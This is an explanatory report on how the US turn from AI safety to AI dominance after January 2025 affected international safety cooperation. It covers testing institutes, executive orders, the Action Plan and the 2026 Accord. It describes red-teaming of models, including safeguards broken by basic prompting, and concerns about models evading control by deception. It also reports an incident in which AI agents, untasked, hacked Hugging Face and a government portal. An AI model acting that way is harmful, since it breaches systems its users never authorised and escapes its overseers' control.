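# The US turn from AI safety to AI dominance and what it did to international safety cooperation

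## What international AI safety cooperation consisted of by January 2025

International AI safety cooperation is the work governments do together to understand and reduce the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Governments created most of its institutions between November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the US presidency. On his first day, Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and his administration built a new policy around deregulation and technological dominance. In 2026 it added national-security oversight of the most capable models. Judging how these changes affected cooperation requires knowing what governments had already set up and how firmly it was established.

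### Frontier AI and the case for testing it before release

"Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) used it for models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and also included specialised systems that could cause harm. The frontier moves every few months, which makes it hard to define in a rule, so governments used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a proxy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that regulating by what a model can do would be more direct, but often nobody knows that until training has ended or the public has the model. By 2024 a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had become a common standard. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in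 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that, so the threshold was above the models then in use and would cover only a handful of very large companies. The proxy works only while more computation keeps producing more capable models, which Belfield openly assumes.

The Bletchley governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in these models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, where they thought capabilities were hard to predict. In early British tests, accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% across language models from 2021 to 2023, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). In other tests, basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately. A government that waits until a model is released to learn what it can do may therefore find out at the same time as the people who want to misuse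 it.

Developers, the companies that train these models, already ran their own tests. The UK government objected in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most testing of the most advanced systems happened inside these companies, where no outsider could verify the results. It also argued that only governments can test for some national-security dangers, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

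### What a testing institute does and cannot do

A testing institute is a government body that evaluates frontier AI. Britain's testing institute, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. The institute's job was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers.

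Its evaluations begin with broad, automated question sets, which take little effort to run and show roughly what a model knows about subjects such as chemistry or hacking. Human experts use the scores to decide what to examine more closely. They then try to draw dangerous help out of the model or break its safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. Other studies measure "human uplift", which is how much further a would-be attacker gets with the model than with an ordinary internet search. Staff also test AI agents, systems that make longer plans and use tools such as a web browser with little supervision. A pre-deployment evaluation combines some of these tests before a model goes on sale.

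UK AISI was not a regulator and could not compel developers to hand over models, so its work depended on companies granting access. Leading companies had pledged to the prime minister that they would give the Taskforce access, but the UK government wrote only that it would seek the same for the institute. UK AISI would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, so a developer could release a model regardless of the institute's findings. The government also conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities.

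The UK AI Safety Institute was small, with about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and hopes of reaching 50 to 60 by the end of that year. It could not test every new model, so it chose among them using rough estimates of risk, based on how much computation went into training a model and how widely available it would be.

The American counterpart, US AISI, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists its founding tasks as developing standards for testing AI models, providing test environments, evaluating the most advanced models, and aligning its work with UK AISI's. Like UK AISI, US AISI got its models by agreement.

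### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced UK AISI on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) by his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. On 1 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to support an international research network, while accepting that national approaches might differ. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full one, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

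The next day a smaller group, ten countries and the EU but not China, met ten companies and went further by backing testing before and after deployment. Under the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government would make sure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in its country. It would also plan to share results with the countries where a model would be deployed, when it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Eight of the ten companies were American, so most of the responsibility for evaluations fell to the United States, and other governments would depend a good deal on what Washington and the companies chose to share.

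US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced US AISI at the summit and promised that it would formally partner with the British institute, Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters. The two governments set out the partnership in a memorandum in 2024. By mid-2024, Japan and Singapore had also founded institutes, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

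At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the eleven participants in the Bletchley testing session signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They shared an "ambition" to develop a network of institutes. The statement uses the words "may include" to introduce practical steps such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together.

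On 29 August 2024, US AISI signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it would receive their major new models to test before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, US AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies in close collaboration with UK AISI. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

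The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which followed from the ambition set out at Seoul, published its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul but did not join as founders, and Kenya joined without having signed. The members planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Their plans for testing mentioned joint exercises, in which several institutes test the same models and compare results. The United States took the chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Raimondo, whose successors held a different view two months later, told the meeting that advancing AI "as quickly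 as possible, just because we can" was not smart, TIME reported.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

American participation rested on an executive order that President Joe Biden had issued two days before Bletchley. Such orders direct federal agencies, and a later president can revoke them. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts make biological or similar weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception.

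Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents authority over private industry for national defence, to make developers of such models report to the government. They had to disclose

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who held the model's weights, the trained parameters themselves, and how the holder guarded them;
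- the results of their red-team tests, including, until NIST issued guidance, any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

Until the Commerce Department set more detailed conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its maximum rate, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

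NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for testing, and the Energy Department had to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Biden's stated policy was to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", and the State Department was to lead work on an international framework for managing AI's risks.

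Under the order, developers reported on tests they had run themselves, but they needed no licence and their models did not have to pass a government test before release. A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce confirmed in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that companies had notified it of test results, training plans and computing clusters. A rule to make the reports quarterly was still a proposal. Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

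### Four things "an effect on cooperation" can mean

On that day the Network was sixty days old, the two developer agreements were less than five months old, and UK AISI was less than fifteen months old. Binding requirements, such as Biden's reporting duty, existed only within countries, and nearly all cooperation between governments was voluntary. The Network's mission statement qualifies each of its four areas of work with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A government could stop cooperating without breaking a treaty, and if it did so quietly, there might be no visible sign. The record is also so short that it is hard to tell an arrangement that declined after January 2025 from one that would never have achieved much.

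One kind of cooperation was access to models, meaning whether a testing institute could examine a model at all, how long before release, and on what terms. In January 2025, US AISI had memoranda with two developers, while UK AISI had pledges from companies and had begun pre-deployment testing. Most of those companies were foreign, so British access is a sensitive indicator of American decisions.

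The institutes' joint technical work consists of running the same tests, agreeing on methods and lending each other staff. Much of this was still only planned. The UK AI Safety Institute had at least moved closer to the companies with an office in San Francisco, which its *Fourth progress report* announced.

Political commitments are signatures, votes and declarations. They are the easiest evidence of cooperation to collect, since governments publish them, but probably the weakest, since a government gives up little by signing a non-binding text. A government may refuse to sign a declaration while its engineers keep testing models with foreign colleagues, or it may sign and then refuse to share a model.

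Information exchange covers the test results, incident reports and warnings that governments pass to one another. The founders of UK AISI wanted it to be a trusted intermediary, partly because competition law and intellectual property limit what companies can tell one another. Information exchange is the hardest kind of cooperation to observe from outside. UK AISI keeps details of its methods confidential and publishes only some of its results, so the lack of published exchanges is poor evidence that none took place.

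### Rival explanations

A clear fall in any of these would not show that the change in American policy caused it. Britain, for example, was revising its own priorities. The government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier AI development but had not yet done so by the time of *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In January 2025, the month of Trump's inauguration, the British government launched an AI Opportunities Action Plan about seizing the benefits of the technology. If UK AISI later dropped a subject or changed its emphasis, it may have been following British ministers' priorities, and the timing alone would not show whether they or American policy had influenced it.

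The models changed too, most of all in their ability to find and exploit software flaws. CIO Dive, a trade publication, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model "upended the White House's calculus on AI". The administration had called Biden's reporting rule overly burdensome, but because of Mythos, it sought a role in evaluating models. The Congressional Research Service found that the administration's 2026 order on advanced AI contains tasks similar to some of Biden's, though it relies on voluntary oversight. Restrictions from 2026 might therefore reflect what the new models could do, and a different president facing the same models might have imposed some of them.

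OpenAI and Anthropic signed the August 2024 memoranda during a push for regulation that included a contested Californian bill (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024). The timing does not prove a motive, but developers have their own interests. A company that finds it useful to give a foreign institute access to its models one year may find it less useful the next, even if no government tells it to change course.

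Technological rivalry between the United States and China predates this cooperation. The first Trump administration tightened restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese technology companies between 2018 and 2020, and in 2021 a commission set up by Congress warned that America was not prepared to compete in AI, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. By 2024 the United States also had controls on exports of advanced chips. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but took no part in the next day's session on testing, and Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China was not a member of the Network. Biden was president during both events, so China's exclusion from joint testing was not an effect of what Trump did in 2025.

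## What US policy documents have said since January 2025

A president can use an executive order to change what a testing institute works on and whom its staff may talk to, but he can put a duty on a company only where a statute allows it, as the Defense Production Act did for Biden's reporting rule. Much of what the Trump administration has published on frontier AI has less force than an order, including a vice president's speech, a plan made up of recommendations and a one-page accord that six companies signed voluntarily. Other governments appear in these texts mostly as customers or rivals, and several of the texts do not mention them.

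### Orders 14148 and 14179

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting duty. He did so through Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. The AI order was paragraph (ggg) of the list, according to the note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

Three days later he signed Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It deals with what agencies had done under Order 14110, which had already been revoked, though law firms' summaries often credit 14179 with the revocation. Trump told his advisers for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security to review every policy, regulation and action taken under 14110 and identify any that might be "inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind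 these "as appropriate", and grant every exemption the law allowed until they finished. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government buys and uses AI.

| | Order 14110 (Biden, October 2023) | Order 14179 (Trump, January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI | To "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" |
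| Duties on developers | Report training plans, protection of weights and red-team results for models above 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Government testing | NIST to write testing guidelines; Energy Department to build tools for nuclear, biological and chemical threats | Nothing new; officials to review the work already under way |
| Main task for officials | Dozens of separate assignments to agencies | Review the old order's results; write an action plan within 180 days |
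| Other countries | Promote safety principles abroad, "including our competitors"; State Department to lead work on an international framework | No allies, partners or international bodies; the United States is to stay "the global leader" |

Executive Order 14110 took up 36 pages of the Federal Register, while Order 14179 takes up less than two pages of the official compilation of presidential documents. The word "safe" appears only once in Order 14179, in the title of Order 14110, which Trump had just revoked.

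The last row of the table means that Trump removed the State Department's instruction to work on an international framework for AI's risks, not that he told it to stop. Anyone in the department who wanted to continue needed another reason. US AISI was in a similar position. Neither of Trump's orders cancelled its memoranda with Britain, OpenAI or Anthropic, but three White House advisers could now examine its work as a possible obstacle to dominance.

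### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave foreign governments their first long explanation of the new policy on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. He spoke for fifteen and a half minutes, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him as saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety"; his subject was "AI opportunity". The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

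Vance named four priorities, as summarised in Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025): American AI technology should be the gold standard worldwide, governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI should be free of ideological bias, and its growth should favour workers. He invited other countries to develop AI with American firms. He also said that some governments had used AI to censor speech, watch their citizens or steal data, and warned that the administration would "block such efforts full stop" (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

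In his speech, he gave no orders but told other governments that Washington now wanted commercial cooperation. He objected to regulation, but neither the British nor the American institute had the power to regulate. A government could therefore agree with the whole speech and still want its engineers to find out, with British help, whether a new model can assist in making a pathogen. By June 2025, both governments had removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

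### The Action Plan and its "AI global alliance"

The plan that Order 14179 had called for came out on 23 July 2025. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and the domestic part on innovation is the longest, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The plan recommends actions for agencies to carry out with their existing powers and budgets, and nobody can sue an agency for ignoring one. Alongside it, Trump signed three orders that did bind agencies, on data centres, ideological bias in the AI that the government buys, and exports.

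The diplomacy part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* is the administration's fullest account of what it wants from other countries. The plan says that America must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world" and should turn its present lead into "an enduring global alliance" while keeping adversaries from free-riding on American investment. Under the terms quoted by MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the United States would export hardware, models, software, applications and standards "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It would also "induce key allies to adopt complementary AI protection systems and export controls", and the State Department would write a strategy to keep allies from selling adversaries the technologies that Washington was trying to withhold.

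A country would join the proposed alliance by buying American technology and would then take on American export rules. In return it would get access to the products. MeriTalk compares the alliance to NATO, but that is too generous, because NATO members owe one another defence. None of the headings in the diplomacy part concerns testing models jointly with other governments, although the Network was eight months old and the United States chaired it.

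Trump issued a separate order for the export half of the scheme, whose text is in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips to applications, and the government helps to finance and promote the ones it selects. Commerce also houses the American testing institute, so by autumn 2025 one department was responsible for both selling American AI to foreign governments and testing it for flaws. Foreign partners had reason to wonder which job came first, though the two need not conflict, since a buyer may well pay more for a tested model.

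The plan describes international bodies mainly as places where China has too much influence. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the White House wanted American diplomats to push for rules that promote innovation in those bodies.

The plan also covered security testing at some length. It gave CAISI, the renamed American institute, the job of evaluating foreign AI systems for back doors and other malicious behaviour, and of comparing the capabilities of American and rival models. The White House wanted American models examined too, because they lead the field and their risks are therefore "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" before long. The administration made this argument for testing frontier models, which does not draw on Bletchley, nearly a year before it asked developers for early access.

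### The campaign against state laws

After Executive Order 14110 was revoked, the binding US rules on frontier models were state laws. California had passed a law on frontier transparency, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. On 11 December, Trump had signed an order against such laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It cites Order 14179 and refers in its opening to American "dominance across many domains".

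Mondaq's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order On Federal AI Policy Framework* lists the administration's three reasons. The first is that start-ups cannot cope with fifty sets of rules. The second is that some states force developers to build in what the order calls ideological bias, with Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as the example. The third is that some states in effect regulate beyond their borders.

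An executive order cannot strike down a state law, and Trump's did not attempt to. He used the tools he had, which Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) describes:

- The attorney general set up a task force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission had the same deadline for explaining when its own statute overrides state rules that make developers alter a model's "truthful outputs".
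- States that kept onerous laws risked losing their share of about $21 billion in unspent broadband money.

In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework, a set of proposals for a federal law that would have no force unless Congress enacted them. At the start of June, a bipartisan proposal to temporarily suspend certain state AI laws was still a discussion draft, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

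The federal campaign against state AI laws affects other countries, even though none of it mentions them. British or Japanese officials can learn how an American developer handles catastrophic risk from what California law requires it to publish. If the campaign succeeded and Congress did not replace the state laws, those officials would have only what the company or the US government chose to tell them.

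### June 2026: early access for the security agencies

In spring 2026 the administration began asking, for the first time, to see the most capable models early. Anthropic's Mythos model was probably the cause. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the resulting order as an attempt to shore up the country's cyber defences "as models like Mythos reveal shocking cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The order names no model and refers only to "new national security considerations", so the link to Mythos rests on reporters and lawyers who followed the drafting. They agree on the link, and the order's content is consistent with it, since nearly all of it is about hacking.

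Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for the AI executive order on 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He signed on 2 June without a ceremony. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that developers were to give the government a month with a model, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Both can be right, since there may have been several drafts and changing 90 days to 30 would alter only a few words.

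The text of Order 14409 is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its arrangement for frontier models, which agencies had 60 days to set up, works like this:

1. Federal agencies build a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
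2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and Trump added a clause saying the section must not be read as creating a licence or permit for new models. In *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) note that the White House insisted on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. They nevertheless call the order the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance to date.

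Trump's order asks developers for their models but makes this voluntary, whereas Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on their own tests without asking for the models. Biden's requirement depended on the amount of computation used in training. Under Trump's order, agencies measure the capability itself, which is more direct, but they do so in secret and only for hacking. The order does not mention biological weapons, which were prominent in 14110.

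Steps 3 and 4 affect whether and when foreign testing institutes see a model before its public release. The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, so the US government sees it first, then those partners, then the public. The order doesn't limit "trusted partners" to Americans, but it doesn't explicitly include allies either, and Trump's examples of infrastructure operators who should get help are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Officials and developers had to decide case by case whether UK AISI could be a trusted partner. The order thus gave the US government a say in who receives a model early, with the companies' consent. Export controls, which the government applied to Anthropic's models in the same year, are separate and compulsory.

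The choice of agencies also moved the work away from Britain's usual counterpart, CAISI, which the text does not name. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead. Trump gave the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a right to be consulted, the same as the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House office for cybersecurity policy (ONCD). The text leaves open how this affected cooperation with Britain. The change might have made cooperation harder, since UK AISI's agreement was with the American institute and classified results are hard to share. It might also have made little difference, because American and British signals intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets since the 1940s, and that established channel may be more useful than a memorandum.

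Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) calls the new order "a notable evolution" from the earlier focus on removing rules. The administration does not acknowledge a change. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and presents the order as the next step. This claim of continuity has some merit, given what the Action Plan had already assigned to CAISI. Still, in January 2025 the White House treated government involvement in frontier models as a barrier to remove, and seventeen months later it was asking to see the models before anyone else outside the companies developing them.

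### Agents that broke in, and the September Accord

The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, found that a swarm of the company's own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July. OpenAI's agents also hacked into other websites, including an Australian government portal (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets. Other developers then reported similar incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

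Trump signed the June order before the Hugging Face attack, so these intrusions cannot have prompted it, although people sometimes cite them together with Mythos as the cause of the turn towards security. The order targeted criminals, directing the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September was the first of these documents to address agents that break in without anyone intending it.

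Trump signed the Accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That wording is much better evidence of a cause than the timing is.

The companies agreed to four layers of control over their models. They monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that faults are fixed. No government, American or foreign, has a part in any of the four layers. Business Standard's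 *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Its signatories thought it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads the Accord as moving in the opposite direction from the June order. In June the president wanted the government to scrutinise models before release, and in September he endorsed what he called "self-policing". This reading seems right about who checks the models. But the Accord goes further than the order in subject matter, since it brings back biological and chemical threats and adds the behaviour of the models themselves. The 2026 turn towards security was therefore real but uneven, and neither document put a legal duty on developers.

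After the Accord was signed, officials met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company was to have an internal team and an external auditor in place and to announce how it would introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees would "aim to" have met by then. These are still promises, but the deadlines allow outsiders to check whether the companies kept them.

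### "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials must use the new term in correspondence and other non-statutory documents as far as the law permits, and they had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition for Congress. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the order does not use the term in that sense. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that, under the Marine Corps' guidance for applying the order, "SI" covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stay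 the same. As a result of the order, American diplomats now negotiate using a term that few of their counterparts use. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 53% of Americans preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred the new term.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, at the beginning of February 2027. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump told them to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. That list does not include foreign governments, and none of the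 leaders is from the State Department or Commerce. The Force could still talk to London, but it was designed with domestic politics in mind.

### Guardrails at home, no "globalist regulation"

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for AI development to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic led with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation. The Accord clearly reflects only the proposal for outside evaluators. Coordination on pace has since led to antitrust suits against the companies, which Crowell & Moring mention. The president had already opposed global cooperation.

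Trump's own statements varied considerably that autumn. In September he told an audience by telephone that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Asked about oversight at the end of that month, he answered, "I have a DOJ, I have an FBI. That's your guardrail over here", according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). In other words, prosecutors would deal with harm after it occurred. In November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and offered to work with them on safeguards, provided that these did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. It was unclear which safeguards he meant, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

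The president did not change his position on rules made jointly with other countries. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the same speech, he acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. The two November statements are compatible, because a president can accept safeguards that Congress writes and reject any that an international body writes. He can also hold talks with a rival about incidents, as he had agreed to do with China in September. He has not objected in general terms to governments comparing test results, which involves no regulation.

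### The administration's reasons, and how well they hold

The cost of regulation is the reason given in every document. It is strongest as an argument against state laws, because a small company selling across America may have to follow many of them. It is a weak argument against Executive Order 14110, because Biden's reporting threshold was higher than the computing power used to train any model then in use, and a company that can pay for a training run of that size can afford to report it. A defender of Trump's decision could answer that the threshold was fixed while computing keeps getting cheaper, so the reporting requirement would eventually have reached smaller companies. That is true, but it is a reason to raise the threshold rather than revoke the order.

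In Paris, Vance suggested that when a very large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. Compliance costs about the same for a large firm as for a small one, so the large firm may welcome rules because they keep rivals out. Economists have documented this in other industries, and the argument's convenience for the administration is no reason to dismiss it. But it is hard to reconcile with the Accord, under which six of the richest companies in the field "meet regularly to establish standards" for everyone who trains or deploys frontier models. Crowell & Moring think the arrangement may raise antitrust concerns.

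Trump brings up China whenever he explains his AI policy. The White House website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* states the underlying belief: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". If that is so, anything that slows American developers hands influence to Beijing. Trump also claims that China "has no guardrails", which is false, since China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023. Whether American rules could make the country lose its lead depends on the rule. A long compulsory review might delay a release by months. Comparing test methods with British engineers takes no time from developers, and may save them some if the two governments then accept one set of tests. The race with China is therefore a much better argument against licensing than against the kind of cooperation that existed in January 2025.

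In the Action Plan, the White House also complained that many international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had used these bodies to shape standards for surveillance technology. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, published experts' comments on the plan in *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*. One expert replied that countering China in the United Nations or the International Telecommunication Union takes money and staff inside those organisations, and that the administration's other policies worked against providing them. Another, Kat Duffy, welcomed the plan's support for evaluating frontier models but thought that it "sputters on diplomacy". Neither of the White House's complaints applied to the Network, which had no power to regulate and did not include China.

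### From text to conduct

Officials do not always do what a document tells them, and they do many things that no document mentions. The December 2025 order required a task force to be ready to sue states within a month. As the March deadlines approached, Mondaq reported no lawsuits from it, partly because the Commerce Department first had to name the state laws. By June the Justice Department had joined a case that xAI had brought against Colorado, so the legal attack began several months later than the order's text suggested. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but little changed beyond its name, logo and web address, and its programmes and partnerships continued "uninterrupted".

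The gap is wider for foreign partners because the texts often don't mention them. Order 14409 does not disclose which developers handed over models, what the NSA found, or whether the NSA told British officials. Order 14179 neither prohibited nor required American officials to keep testing models with British colleagues after January 2025. Whether they did so depended on their budgets, superiors and remaining staff.

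## How the two institutes changed in mandate, money and staff

Both testing institutes survived the change in American policy. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the United States renamed its own in June, and NIST renamed the American one again in autumn 2026. The new names are weaker evidence of change than people have assumed, because renaming an institute is easy. The institutes' work, budgets, staff and superiors changed at other times, and some of these hardly changed at all.

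### Britain drops the word "safety"

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation.

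Kyle ruled out two topics, bias and freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that other parts of his department already dealt with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Open models are ones that anyone can download, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose sudden rise he had mentioned in Munich.

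The institute's remit still included the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. In his letter, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on dangers that come from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* also lists "how AI could undermine human control" among the subjects the institute's scientists wanted to understand.

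Critics expected a narrower institute. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* argued that "safety" would also have covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national-security uses of frontier AI.

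The AI Security Institute's later work only partly supports the critics. Its partnerships with defence and intelligence bodies grew, but in June 2026 it still listed research on alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), controlling systems that do not, AI's influence over people's views, and how society can withstand widespread use of AI. In February 2026, its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers, announced 60 funded projects and £27 million in total funding.

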